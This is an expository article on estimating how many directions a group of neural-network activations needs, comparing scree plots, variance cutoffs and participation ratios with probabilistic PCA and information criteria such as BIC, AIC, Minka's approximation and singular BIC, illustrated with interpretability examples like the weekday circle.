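# Choosing the dimension of feature subspaces in neural network activations with probabilistic PCA and BIC

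## What it means for a group of activations to need k directions

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which properties of the input a trained neural network represents and how it computes with them. Researchers study these through activations, where an activation is the vector of p numbers that the network produces at one layer for one input position. In a language model, an input position is a token (a word or a piece of one), and p is 768 in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B.

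Researchers often collect activations that have something in common, such as those from tokens that name a day of the week, and ask how many directions of the p-dimensional space the group needs. Erasing a concept from a model, or steering the model along it, requires deciding which directions belong to the concept. Using too few directions leaves part of the concept unchanged, while using too many disturbs unrelated information. One approach is to fit a probabilistic PCA model for each candidate number of directions k and choose among the models with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC).

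### Activations, features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, by one direction in activation space or by several. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, add a causal condition: the structure in activation space must predict the concept, and changing it must change the model's behaviour to match. The simplest picture gives every feature one direction. An activation h is then roughly a weighted sum,

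h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …,

where φᵢ is the direction of feature i and αᵢ is the strength of that feature in this input.

Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. More than p directions cannot all be orthogonal in a p-dimensional space, so the network has to use directions that overlap a little, which works if few features are active at once. Barez and colleagues class this as a hypothesis about language models, not an established fact, since its main sign, single neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, can have other causes. If the hypothesis holds, counting directions is harder because an activation from the weekday group also carries contributions from whatever else the sentence is about, and some of these lie along the weekday directions.

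The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool for separating such mixtures. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, nearly all of which are zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions, each scaled by its own latent. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many latents at once, so each activation becomes a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

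### Why one feature may need several directions

Each SAE latent has a single direction, but some concepts need more than one. For example, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2025) shows that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the seven days of the week around a circle, in calendar order. With Monday as day 0, day d sits near the point (cos 2πd/7, sin 2πd/7) in some plane of activation space. The feature needs two directions because a single direction can't preserve this arrangement. A line in calendar order puts Sunday and Monday at opposite ends although they are neighbours, and projecting the circle onto a line brings together days from opposite arcs.

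There is some dispute about whether points on the circle between the days mean anything. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved an early-layer activation of Llama-3.1-8B around the ring at constant speed and found that the model's output changed little near each weekday and rapidly in between. They concluded that the model has seven discrete states that happen to lie in a circle. This doesn't affect the number of directions needed, because seven points on a circle span the same plane as the whole circle.

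It does make a difference to another quantity that also goes by the name of dimension. The linear dimension of a set of activations is the number of directions needed to span its variation. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to say where on the set a point lies. A circle has linear dimension 2 and intrinsic dimension 1, since one angle fixes the position. (Seven isolated points have intrinsic dimension 0.)

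The gap between the two can be much wider than that. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps track of the number of characters since the last line break. The count is one number, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. But when they averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages traced a twisting curve, with 95% of its variance in six dimensions. The model doesn't store the count along a line, even though a linear regression on the activations predicts it with an R² of 0.985. A quantity can be read off from a single direction even when the network uses several to represent it. Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise between using 150 orthogonal directions, which would be wasteful, and using one, which would leave neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart.

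PCA and probabilistic PCA estimate only linear dimension, which is also what uses up room in the network. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) models an activation as a sum of points on several curved surfaces, each inside its own small subspace. Superposition begins in this model when the linear dimensions of those subspaces add up to more than p. A low intrinsic dimension doesn't guarantee a low linear dimension, because a surface with few coordinates may still spread across many directions (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026, *Structuring Sparsity*).

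An estimate of k does not show how many concepts a subspace represents. A three-dimensional subspace may hold one feature that needs three directions, or three unrelated features with one direction each. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, saw the second case in synthetic data with known features, where a single three-direction block learned by their method sometimes absorbed as many as three separate one-directional features. Counting dictionary features can also overstate the number of concepts. Ten sparse dictionary features cover the character-count curve, each active on its own stretch, but the curve represents only one quantity. Deciding whether a multi-dimensional feature splits into smaller ones takes separate tests.

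### How researchers form the group

All of this requires a group of activations, and there are several ways to get one. The most direct is to group them by label, which means writing prompts that mention the concept, or finding them in a corpus, and recording the activation at the relevant token.

A second way is to cluster activations without labels. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) started from K-means clusters and fitted up to 32,000 Gaussian regions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each region has a centre and a few directions that describe the variation around it. They used ten directions for every region, as a compromise between detail and computing resources. A selection criterion might choose this number instead.

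A third way starts from SAE latents. Engels and colleagues clustered latents with similar decoder directions, then rebuilt each activation from the latents in a single cluster, which removes much of the unrelated content. Other researchers instead group latents that fire together. The two methods can produce different clusters. Bhalla and colleagues took the top three latents for each of three known concepts (colours, days and temperature) and tested which similarity measures grouped the nine latents correctly. Measures based on joint firing separated the concepts cleanly, but similarity of decoder directions did not.

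The number of directions depends on which activations are in the group. Gupta and colleagues recorded activations at the weekday token in sentences that gave a clock time and a day, using 22 times and seven days. The direction with the most variance tracked the time, and the weekday circle appeared only in the second and third directions. Counting directions in that group should give at least three. Averaging over the times first, which leaves one average per weekday, should give about two, because it removes the variation due to time. Both counts are valid, but only the second measures the weekday feature by itself.

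The directions in which activations vary also depend on the size of the cluster, so splitting a broad cluster into narrow ones changes which directions can be found. Shafran and colleagues describe a broad cluster about films that varies by genre, and a narrow one around the single token "National" that varies by the context in which the word appears.

### Covariance, eigenvalues and the group mean

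Write the activations in a group as x₁, …, xₙ and their mean as x̄. The covariance matrix is the p × p matrix

S = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ.

For any unit vector u, the variance of the group along u is uᵀSu. The eigenvectors of S are orthogonal directions u₁, …, u_p that satisfy Suⱼ = λⱼuⱼ, and the eigenvalue λⱼ is the variance along uⱼ. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance and are numbered from largest to smallest. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the first k directions, and no other k orthogonal directions capture more variance.

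The formula first subtracts the mean, which removes a direction. Groups of activations usually sit well away from the origin, so without the subtraction the largest eigenvalue mostly reflects where the group is rather than how it varies. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) explains that its dimension measures shrink on uncentred text embeddings because the mean direction dominates the spectrum. Centring also limits how many directions a small group can have. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how models represent different languages, eleven language averages leave at most ten directions of variation, and seven weekday averages likewise leave at most six.

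The dimension k counts only directions in which activations vary within the group, so it may leave out the feature that defines the group. A feature that is active at the same strength in every member affects only the mean, not S. For example, if every token in a group expresses refusal to the same degree, the refusal direction has no variance there and k will not include it.

The measured scatter also depends on which mean is subtracted. In natural text, Gupta and colleagues found that activations for the same weekday scatter by 0.65 of the ring's radius, not far short of the 0.90 between neighbouring days. When they put each of the seven days into the same sentence and subtracted that sentence's mean over the seven days, the scatter fell to 0.23. Most of the original scatter came from context shifting all seven days together.

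In an ideal case, we could find k by counting the nonzero eigenvalues. For example, seven equally spaced points on a circle of radius R give two eigenvalues of R²/2 and zeros everywhere else. But real groups with more activations than dimensions almost never have an eigenvalue of exactly zero, because context and other features put some variance in every direction. Choosing k therefore requires deciding which eigenvalues are large enough to count.

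### The informal rules and how they disagree

In a small example with p = 10, the eigenvalues are 5, 2, 1.3 and seven of 0.95, for a total variance of 14.95. Three directions seem to stand out from a uniform background of 0.95, so k = 3 is a natural choice.

The simplest rule is to plot the eigenvalues from largest to smallest (a scree plot) and look for the elbow where the curve levels off. Here the curve is flat after the third value, but by far the steepest drop comes after the first, so one careful person could choose k = 3 and another k = 1.

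Another common rule keeps enough components to reach a fixed share of the total variance. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports the number needed for 95%, and *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) sets its cutoff at 90%. In the example, the first three components hold 55.5% of the variance, and each background direction adds 6.4 percentage points. The 90% rule therefore keeps nine components, and the 95% rule keeps all ten.

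Other measures give a soft count, which need not be a whole number. Stable rank is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, here 14.95/5 = 2.99. The participation ratio is

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²,

which comes to 223.5/37.0 = 6.04. As Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, explain, it equals D when D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, and it barely moves when a tiny extra eigenvalue appears, whereas the rank jumps by one. They also cite a finding that this many leading components typically hold 70–80% of the variance, and six components hold 74.6% here. A close relative, effective rank, is the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares. It gives more weight to the tail of small eigenvalues and comes out at 7.95.

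The last column of the table adds ten more background directions of 0.95 and leaves the three large eigenvalues alone.

| Rule | Original example (p = 10) | With ten more background directions (p = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Scree plot | 1 or 3 | 1 or 3 |
| 90% of variance | 9 | 18 |
| 95% of variance | 10 | 19 |
| Stable rank | 2.99 | 4.89 |
| Participation ratio | 6.04 | 12.99 |

The three strong directions haven't changed, but every numerical rule now gives a higher dimension. Stable rank was right at first only by luck. It can also be too low, since doubling the largest eigenvalue in the original example from 5 to 10 lowers it to 2.00, though no direction has disappeared.

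The soft counts describe how evenly variance spreads over directions, which is more useful for some purposes than an exact count. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, gives the example of a model of formal rank ten with 95% of its variance in two dimensions, and suggests describing its effective dimension as close to two. That is a fair summary, but the other eight directions may still be real. Weak directions can matter in language models, such as those containing the weekday circle, which are weaker than the direction for clock time.

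Chun and colleagues show that the usual estimate of the participation ratio is also too low in small samples. Their approximation reduces to 1/measured ≈ 1/n + 1/true when every coordinate of the layer is recorded, where n is the number of activations. A true value of 100 measured on 100 activations therefore comes out near 50. They derive a correction for this bias, but the corrected figure still measures spread.

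The informal rules also don't depend on n, the number of activations. With fifty activations, an eigenvalue of 1.3 above a background of 0.95 could easily be chance. With fifty thousand, chance would be a very hard explanation to defend, but a 90% cutoff gives the same answer in both cases. Goodness of fit can't determine k either, because adding a direction never makes the fit to the same activations worse. A penalised likelihood is meant to test whether, given n activations, the k-th direction raises the probability of the data enough to justify the parameters it adds.

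## How probabilistic PCA and BIC choose k

PCA assigns no probability to the data, so it has no likelihood to penalise. Probabilistic PCA (PPCA) provides a likelihood by treating the group as draws from a Gaussian distribution in which k directions carry signal. BIC scores the model for each k by its fit minus a penalty for the number of parameters, and selects the k with the highest score. Both terms depend only on n, p and the eigenvalues of S, so a single eigendecomposition is enough to compare every k.

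### The model

PPCA describes each activation as

x = μ + Wz + ε.

Here μ is the group mean and z is a list of k latent numbers, each drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The p × k matrix W maps z to a vector in activation space, and its columns span the subspace of interest. The noise ε is Gaussian, drawn independently for each coordinate with the same variance σ². For the weekday circle, k would be 2 and z would locate an activation in the plane of the circle. Under the model, the activations in that plane would form a round Gaussian cloud with no hole in the middle, because the model represents only means and variances.

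A sum of independent Gaussian vectors is Gaussian, so x has mean μ and covariance

C = WWᵀ + σ²I.

If the columns of W are linearly independent, C has k eigenvalues above σ² and p − k eigenvalues equal to it. σ² is called the noise floor and each eigenvalue above it a spike, so statisticians also call PPCA the spiked covariance model. The cloud is equally wide in every direction when k = 0, and the model can match any covariance matrix when k = p − 1.

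*Exact Dimensionality Selection for Bayesian PCA* (Bouveyron, Latouche and Mattei, 2017) traces the PPCA model to a 1953 paper by Lawley. Lawley, and later Anderson and Rubin (1956), found that the likelihood has stationary points where the columns of W are scaled eigenvectors of S, but did not show which eigenvectors maximize it. Tipping and Bishop proved in *Probabilistic principal component analysis* (1999) that the leading eigenvectors do. Fitting PPCA by maximum likelihood therefore recovers the same subspace as PCA.

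### The best fit in terms of eigenvalues

For given W and σ², and with μ set to the sample mean, the log-likelihood of n activations is

−(n/2) [ p ln 2π + ln |C| + tr(C⁻¹S) ].

The determinant |C| penalises a model that spreads its probability over too large a volume, while the trace term penalises one that allows too little variance in directions where the data vary a lot.

Tipping and Bishop's solution has a closed form. It keeps the k largest sample eigenvalues as they are and replaces all the others by their average,

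vₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + … + λₚ) / (p − k),

which is the estimated noise floor. The fitted signal variance along direction j is λⱼ − vₖ, because noise contributes to the variance in the signal directions too. Take the ten eigenvalues used earlier (5, 2, 1.3 and seven of 0.95). With k = 2 the floor is 7.95/8 = 0.994, so the variance of 5 along the first direction splits into 4.006 of signal and 0.994 of noise.

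At the best fit the trace term always equals p, which leaves

ℓₖ = −(n/2) [ ln λ₁ + … + ln λₖ + (p − k) ln vₖ + p ln 2π + p ].

The last two terms are the same for every k. Nadakuditi and Edelman (2007), in *Sample Size Cognizant Detection of Signals in White Noise*, give the fit in a form that is easier to interpret, as a ratio of two means of the discarded eigenvalues. For real-valued data, and up to a constant, it is

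ℓₖ = (n(p − k)/2) ln (geometric mean / arithmetic mean).

The geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, and the two are equal only when all the numbers are equal. So ℓₖ measures how close to equal the discarded eigenvalues are, which people judge by eye when they read a scree plot.

In small groups the fit can become infinite. Seven weekday averages have at most six nonzero eigenvalues, so setting k = 6 leaves a noise floor of zero. Then ln vₖ goes to minus infinity, and the criterion chooses six directions however large the finite penalty is. Nadakuditi and Edelman note that practitioners with fewer samples than dimensions usually restrict the range of k without a theoretical justification.

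### Counting the parameters

The matrix W has pk entries, but they are not all free. Let R be any k × k rotation. Replacing W by WR changes the entries of W and leaves the covariance alone, since

(WR)(WR)ᵀ = WRRᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ.

No amount of data can distinguish W from WR, so a penalty should not charge for the choice of R. Specifying a rotation in k dimensions takes k(k − 1)/2 angles: none for k = 1, one for k = 2, three for k = 3. Subtracting these and adding one parameter for the noise variance gives

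dₖ = pk − k(k − 1)/2 + 1.

The mean adds another p parameters to every model, but these cancel when two values of k are compared. Sobczyk, Bogdan and Josse (2016) include them in *Bayesian dimensionality reduction with PCA using penalized semi-integrated likelihood*.

The k-th direction adds p − k + 1 parameters. The first direction has p − 1 parameters for its orientation and one for its variance. The second must be orthogonal to the first, so it has one fewer, and so on. In the smallest GPT-2, where p = 768, a model with ten directions has 7,636 covariance parameters, compared with 295,296 for an unrestricted covariance matrix.

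Tipping and Bishop showed how much this restriction reduces prediction error on a small data set about viruses, with 38 examples of 18 variables. They used bootstrap resampling to estimate each model's error, measured as the negative log-likelihood per example. The error was 16.8 with one direction, 14.8 with two and 15.6 with three. The model with an unrestricted covariance matrix, which has 171 parameters to estimate from 38 examples, had an error of 3,193.5.

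### From the marginal likelihood to BIC

Bayesian model comparison uses the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data under a model, averaged over the prior (a distribution over parameter values chosen before seeing the data). If every k is equally plausible beforehand, the k with the highest marginal likelihood is the most probable given the data. The averaging penalises complexity without a separate penalty term, because the prior of a model with many parameters is spread over many settings, most of which fit badly and lower the average.

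The exact average is a hard integral, but the Laplace approximation gives a usable answer. Suppose first that the model has a single parameter θ, with prior density g(θ) and best-fitting value θ̂. Near θ̂ the log-likelihood looks like an upside-down parabola,

ln L(θ) ≈ ln L(θ̂) − (nJ/2)(θ − θ̂)²,

where J is the curvature contributed by an average observation. The likelihood itself is then a bell curve with height L(θ̂) and standard deviation 1/√(nJ). The area under a bell curve is its height times its standard deviation times √(2π). With many observations the curve is so narrow that the prior is nearly constant across it, so

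marginal likelihood ≈ L(θ̂) · g(θ̂) · √(2π / (nJ)).

Taking logarithms gives

ln L(θ̂) − ½ ln n + [ ln g(θ̂) + ½ ln 2π − ½ ln J ].

With d parameters there is a factor of 1/√n for each one, so the second term becomes −(d/2) ln n. Inside the bracket, ½ ln 2π becomes (d/2) ln 2π, and J becomes a d × d matrix whose determinant takes its place. Nothing in the bracket keeps growing with n, while the first two terms do. Dropping the bracket leaves the Bayesian information criterion:

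BICₖ = ℓₖ − ½ dₖ ln n.

The penalty of ½ ln n per parameter reflects how precisely the data determine each parameter. A hundred times more data makes the range of plausible values ten times narrower, so a tenth as much of the prior lies in that range and the penalty rises by ln 10, or about 2.3. Many texts multiply the whole expression by −2 and choose the smallest value, as The Book of Statistical Proofs does in its derivation.

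*Estimating the Dimension of a Model* (Schwarz, 1978) introduced BIC and proved that the terms it omits from the log marginal likelihood stay bounded as n grows. The prior appears only in these terms, so computing BIC doesn't require choosing one. At moderate n, however, the error from omitting them can still be larger than the difference between two candidate models' scores.

Schwarz's proof covered independent observations from a standard family of distributions. *Generalizing the Derivation of the Schwarz Information Criterion* (Cavanaugh and Neath, 1999) extended it to any likelihood that meets certain regularity conditions. In particular, the best-fitting parameter must be unique and the likelihood must curve downwards in every direction around it. PPCA violates this condition when k exceeds the true dimension, and *Asymptotics for Model Selection in Probabilistic Principal Component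 Analysis* (Drton, McCormack and Windisch, 2026) shows that this makes the usual BIC penalty too high.

Engineers applied BIC to eigenvalues before PPCA was named. They wanted to count the radio or sound sources that an array of sensors was picking up, and the standard method was a series of hypothesis tests with thresholds chosen by the user. Wax and Kailath (1983), in *Determining the Number of Signals by Information Theoretic Criteria*, replaced the tests with a criterion to minimise. The journal version is *Detection of signals by information theoretic criteria* (1985). Wax and Kailath call BIC "MDL", for minimum description length, because Rissanen had derived the same formula as the length of a code.

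Wax and Kailath's formulas are for complex-valued signals, so their log-likelihood and parameter count are both roughly double those for real-valued data such as activations. Using their log-likelihood and penalty together on activations makes little difference to the choice of k, but combining their penalty with the real-valued log-likelihood penalizes each direction about twice as much as it should.

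### A worked example

Suppose the ten eigenvalues come from n = 200 activations. Then ½ ln n = 2.65, and the first three directions add 10, 9 and 8 parameters. The table gives log-likelihood and BIC relative to the model with no signal directions.

| k | Noise floor vₖ | Parameters dₖ | Log-likelihood | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.495 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.106 | 11 | 150.9 | 124.4 |
| 2 | 0.994 | 20 | 176.9 | 126.5 |
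| 3 | 0.950 | 28 | 181.5 | 110.0 |
| 4 | 0.950 | 35 | 181.5 | 91.5 |

The first direction raises the log-likelihood by 150.9 and costs 26.5, so it is clearly worth including. The second raises it by 26.0 and costs 23.8, a narrow win. The third raises it by only 4.7 at a cost of 21.2, so BIC selects k = 2. A fourth direction adds nothing, because the remaining eigenvalues are already equal. (In real data they never are, and every extra direction improves the fit a little.)

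The third eigenvalue is clearly larger than the ones after it, but 200 activations are too few to justify the third direction's eight parameters. If the eigenvalues stay the same while n grows, the gain in log-likelihood grows in proportion to n and the BIC penalty only in proportion to ln n, so BIC includes the third direction once n passes about 1,220. A 90% variance cutoff would choose the same k at every n because it depends only on the eigenvalues.

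It also makes the criterion sensitive to activations that aren't independent. If each of the 200 activations appeared seven times, the eigenvalues would not change but n would be 1,400, and BIC would select k = 3 even though the data contained no new information. Neighbouring tokens in a document share context, so treating their activations as independent exaggerates the evidence in the same way, even though they are not exact copies.

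Adding background directions raised the dimensions given by the variance cutoffs and soft counts, but it lowers the k that BIC selects. With ten more eigenvalues of 0.95 and n still 200, the second direction raises the log-likelihood by 31.0, slightly more than before. But its penalty rises from 23.8 to 50.3, because its orientation now has to be specified in twenty coordinates, so BIC selects k = 1. With more activations, BIC selects two directions again at about 360 and three at about 2,800.

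The same algebra gives a general threshold. Let ρ = λₖ/vₖ be the ratio of an eigenvalue to the floor that remains once its direction is removed. When p − k + 1 is much larger than ρ, adding the direction improves BIC if

ρ − 1 − ln ρ > (p − k + 1) (ln n) / n.

With 10,000 activations from GPT-2, which have 768 dimensions, BIC keeps the first direction only if its variance is at least about 2.7 times the floor. With a million activations, 1.15 times is enough. Because the threshold falls as the number of activations grows, a count of directions is hard to interpret without the sample size.

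### AIC and Minka's formula

BIC is one of several ways to set the penalty. Hirotugu Akaike introduced the Akaike information criterion (AIC) in 1973, and it was the first selection criterion to become widely known, according to Cavanaugh and Neath (2019). On the log-likelihood scale it is

AICₖ = ℓₖ − dₖ,

a charge of 1 per parameter whatever the sample size.

AIC is derived without a prior. A fitted model describes the activations used to fit it better than new ones from the same source. For a regular model with enough data, its log-likelihood is therefore about 1 per parameter higher than it would be on new data, and AIC subtracts this excess. AIC thus estimates how well the fitted model would predict, while BIC estimates how probable the model is. Schwarz pointed out that BIC penalizes each parameter more than AIC does once there are at least eight observations, because ½ ln n then exceeds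 1. In the example, AIC also selects k = 2, but it adds the third direction at 344 activations, while BIC adds it at 1,220. Wax and Kailath showed that AIC tends to overestimate the number of signals even in very large samples.

A third option is to keep more of the Laplace approximation. Minka, in *Automatic choice of dimensionality for PCA*, a conference paper from 2000, chose a nearly uninformative prior for PPCA and kept the terms that depend strongly on k. Leaving out constants, the result is

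ln p(data | k) ≈ ℓₖ + ln f(U) + ½(dₖ − 1) ln 2π − ½ ln |A| − (k/2) ln n.

The term f(U) is a uniform prior density over all possible orientations of k orthogonal directions in p dimensions,

f(U) = 2⁻ᵏ ∏ Γ((p − i + 1)/2) π^(−(p − i + 1)/2), with i running from 1 to k,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The term |A| measures how sharply the data determine the orientation. It is the product, over every kept direction i and every later direction j, of

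n (1/λ̃ⱼ − 1/λ̃ᵢ)(λᵢ − λⱼ),

where λ̃ equals the sample eigenvalue for a kept direction and the noise floor vₖ for a discarded one. Each factor is the curvature of the log-likelihood when direction i tilts towards direction j. There is one factor of n for every angle, and collecting them together with the final term gives back BIC's penalty. BIC is what remains after dropping the prior density, the factors of 2π and the eigenvalue part of the curvature.

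Minka's formula charges the three directions quite differently from BIC:

| Direction added | Gain in log-likelihood | AIC charge | BIC charge | Minka's charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (λ = 5) | 150.9 | 10 | 26.5 | 25.1 |
| Second (λ = 2) | 26.0 | 9 | 23.8 | 16.3 |
| Third (λ = 1.3) | 4.7 | 8 | 21.2 | 9.2 |

The penalty for the first direction is nearly the same under BIC and Minka's formula. The penalty for the third is less than half as large under Minka's formula, because that direction's variance is so close to the noise variance that tilting it towards a noise direction barely changes the fit. Many orientations then fit almost equally well, so more of the prior falls on orientations that fit well, and averaging over the prior lowers the score less.

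All three criteria select two directions here, but they differ in how decisively. Exponentiating a difference in log marginal likelihood gives the odds between two models. For two directions over one, BIC gives odds of about 9 to 1 and Minka's formula about 16,000 to 1. For two directions over three, BIC gives about 15 million to 1 and Minka's formula about 100 to 1. Minka's formula selects the third direction once n reaches about 580. The terms that BIC drops therefore still have a large effect at 200 activations in ten dimensions.

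Minka also ran simulations with ten observations in fifteen dimensions, where BIC did poorly even though each of the five signal variances was at least twenty times the noise. He attributed this to BIC being derived from a large-sample approximation. His own formula fails when a kept eigenvalue equals the noise floor, because the curvature is then zero and the score is infinite. This would happen with a fourth direction in the example. Exact ties don't occur in real samples, but near-ties make the approximation unreliable for the same reason.

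To avoid the approximation, Bouveyron and colleagues put Gaussian priors on the entries of W and a gamma prior on the noise variance, and obtained a marginal likelihood in closed form. To derive it, they average over W separately for each observation and multiply the results, although all the observations share one W. The formula therefore depends on the data only through the lengths of the centred vectors. With the prior settings fixed, two groups of vectors with the same lengths would get the same k even if one spanned a plane and the other ten dimensions, so the formula is a doubtful replacement for criteria based on eigenvalues.

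A more accurate marginal likelihood also doesn't guarantee a more useful k. Minka's formula selected 120 dimensions for a set of 301 face images, far more than anyone would use to extract facial features. He took this as a sign that PPCA describes face images poorly, and stressed that these criteria select a model for representing the data accurately, which may not suit other purposes. One such purpose is finding the few directions that belong to a concept, as an interpretability researcher might want to do.

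### Factor analysis and the choice of basis

PPCA assumes equal noise in every direction. Factor analysis relaxes this by giving each coordinate its own noise variance, so the covariance becomes

C = WWᵀ + D,

where D is a diagonal matrix with p free entries. The latent variables then have to explain only the correlations between coordinates, since D can absorb any variance that belongs to one coordinate alone.

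For example, suppose the coordinates are uncorrelated, with variance 5 in the first and 1 in each of the others. PPCA needs one direction to account for the larger variance. Factor analysis needs none, because it can give the first coordinate a noise variance of 5. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees in the plane of the first two coordinates, both coordinates have variance 3, with a covariance of 2 between them. Factor analysis now needs one factor to explain the covariance. PPCA still needs one direction, because rotating the axes doesn't change the cloud of points.

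This follows from the symmetries of the two models, which Tipping and Bishop describe. Rotating the axes doesn't change the PPCA dimension, but rescaling individual coordinates can. Factor analysis behaves the opposite way. Invariance to rotation is usually more useful for activations, because a feature can point in any direction and the number of directions it needs shouldn't depend on the choice of axes. PPCA is also easier to fit. Its first direction is the same for every k, while factor analysis needs an iterative fit for each k and may find entirely different factors each time.

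PPCA assumes the same noise variance in every coordinate, so it can count uneven noise as signal. *Model selection with Probabilistic PCA and Factor Analysis (FA)*, a demonstration from the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, compares the two methods on synthetic low-rank data, using cross-validation to choose the dimension. When every coordinate has the same noise variance, both methods recover the true rank. When the noise variances differ, PCA overestimates the rank because a single noise variance can't account for the extra variance in a coordinate with unusually strong noise.

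## Large-sample theory when the Gaussian model is true

If a group of activations follows the PPCA model with r signal directions, the probability that BIC selects r approaches 1 as the group grows. But BIC penalizes a surplus direction twice as heavily as the marginal likelihood does, so it can miss weak directions at moderate sample sizes.

### What consistency guarantees

A criterion is consistent if the probability of selecting r tends to 1 as n grows while p stays fixed. Every model with more than r directions also contains the true covariance matrix, so a consistent criterion selects the smallest correct model.

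A model with fewer than r directions can't reproduce the true covariance, so its log-likelihood falls below that of the r-direction model by an amount proportional to n. Directions beyond r fit only chance variation, and the resulting gain in log-likelihood doesn't keep growing with n. A penalty that grows without limit, but more slowly than n, will therefore eventually lead to the selection of exactly r directions. BIC is consistent because its penalty grows like ln n. AIC's penalty doesn't grow with n, so using AIC still yields too many directions in some fraction of samples, however large they are.

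When the data are two-dimensional noise with equal variance in every direction (p = 2, r = 0), adding one direction to the model raises the log-likelihood by more than g with probability e⁻ᵍ in large samples. The direction adds two parameters, so AIC requires a gain of 2 and wrongly adds the direction 13.5% of the time at every large n. BIC requires a gain of ln n, so it makes this error with probability 1/n, or once in 10,000 groups of 10,000 activations.

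A wide range of penalties would achieve consistency, as Drton and Plummer (2013) point out in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*. Doubling or halving BIC's penalty, for example, would preserve it. BIC uses exactly ½ ln n per parameter because this is supposed to match the marginal likelihood.

### Where the derivation of BIC fails

The Laplace approximation behind BIC needs a likelihood with a single peak, and Bouveyron and colleagues describe a simple case where this fails. Suppose the data lie close to a line because they have only one signal direction, but the model allows two signal directions. Infinitely many planes contain the line, and the data provide no basis for preferring any of them.

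A rotation can turn the surplus columns of W into zeros, which have no orientation to estimate. The model is singular at such a point, meaning that its Fisher information matrix (the expected curvature of the log-likelihood) loses rank. Drton and colleagues show that singular points remain even after removing the harmless freedom to rotate W. In the k-direction model, these are exactly the covariance matrices that k − 1 directions could also produce. The approximation therefore fails whenever k exceeds r.

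Their smallest example has p = 2 and k = 1. W is then a pair of numbers (w₁, w₂), and the covariance matrix has three distinct entries:

w₁² + σ², w₁w₂ and w₂² + σ².

The matrix of derivatives of the three distinct covariance entries with respect to w₁, w₂ and σ² has determinant −2(w₁² + w₂²). This is nonzero unless W = 0, where the rank of the Fisher information drops from 3 to 1. At that point, a small change in σ² changes the covariance in proportion to the change, but a small change in W changes it only in proportion to the square of the change.

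This makes the peak much wider. If W has length w, it raises the variance along its direction by w². The log-likelihood falls with the square of the change in variance, so the drop is proportional to nw⁴ instead of nw². Plausible values of w₁ and w₂ extend to about n^(−1/4), whereas the Laplace approximation assumes n^(−1/2). With 10,000 activations and a noise variance of 1, the plausible range is around 0.1 instead of 0.01. The two entries of W each contribute a factor of n^(−1/4) to the marginal likelihood and σ² contributes the usual n^(−1/2), which gives n^(−1) in total instead of the n^(−3/2) that BIC assumes.

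Drton and colleagues checked both rates by simulation. They estimated the marginal likelihood using 7,000 draws from the prior, for sample sizes from 50 to 500. They then subtracted the log-likelihood of the true distribution from the log marginal likelihood and plotted the difference against ln n. For pure noise, the slope was −1.00, compared with a theoretical value of −1. For data with variances of 2 and 1, where the one-direction model is regular, the slope was −1.44, compared with a theoretical value of −1.5.

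The slower rate depends on the prior as well as the model. The theory assumes a smooth prior density on W that is positive everywhere, including at zero. In the two-dimensional example, the one-direction model contains every covariance matrix, so a smooth prior placed directly on the covariance matrix would restore BIC's rate of n^(−3/2). Drton and Plummer add that if the prior density is zero at the singular points, the correct penalty can exceed BIC's.

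### The corrected price of a surplus direction

The learning coefficient is the number that multiplies ln n in the penalty that matches the marginal likelihood. In a regular model it equals half the number of parameters. For a PPCA model with k directions and data with r ≤ k, Drton and colleagues proved that it is

c(k, r) = (pk + r(p − k + 1) + 2) / 4.

The log marginal likelihood is then ℓₖ − c(k, r) ln n, plus an error that stays bounded as n grows. At r = k the formula becomes

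c(k, k) = (2pk − k² + k + 2) / 4 = ½ (pk − k(k − 1)/2 + 1) = ½ dₖ,

so BIC's penalty is correct for the model with the true dimension. For larger k, the formula can be rearranged as

c(k, r) = ½ dᵣ + ¼ (p − r)(k − r).

The penalty for the r real directions is the same as under BIC. Each surplus column of W has p − r entries outside the real subspace, and each of these adds ¼ ln n to the penalty instead of ½ ln n, as in two dimensions. One surplus direction therefore adds ¼(p − r) ln n, half of BIC's ½(p − r) ln n. In a layer of width 768 with ten real directions and 10,000 activations, an eleventh direction adds about 1,745 to the corrected penalty, compared with about 3,490 under BIC.

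A penalty that is too high excludes real directions with weak signals as well as spurious ones, because we have to set the penalty before we know which directions are real.

### How sBIC copes with an unknown r

The corrected penalty depends on r, the quantity to be estimated. Replacing r with the number of nonzero columns in the fitted model would just give BIC again, because a model fitted with k directions almost always has k nonzero columns, however small some of them are.

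Drton and Plummer's solution is the singular Bayesian information criterion (sBIC), which averages over the possible values of r. For each j up to k, let

A(k, j) = exp(ℓₖ) · n^(−c(k, j))

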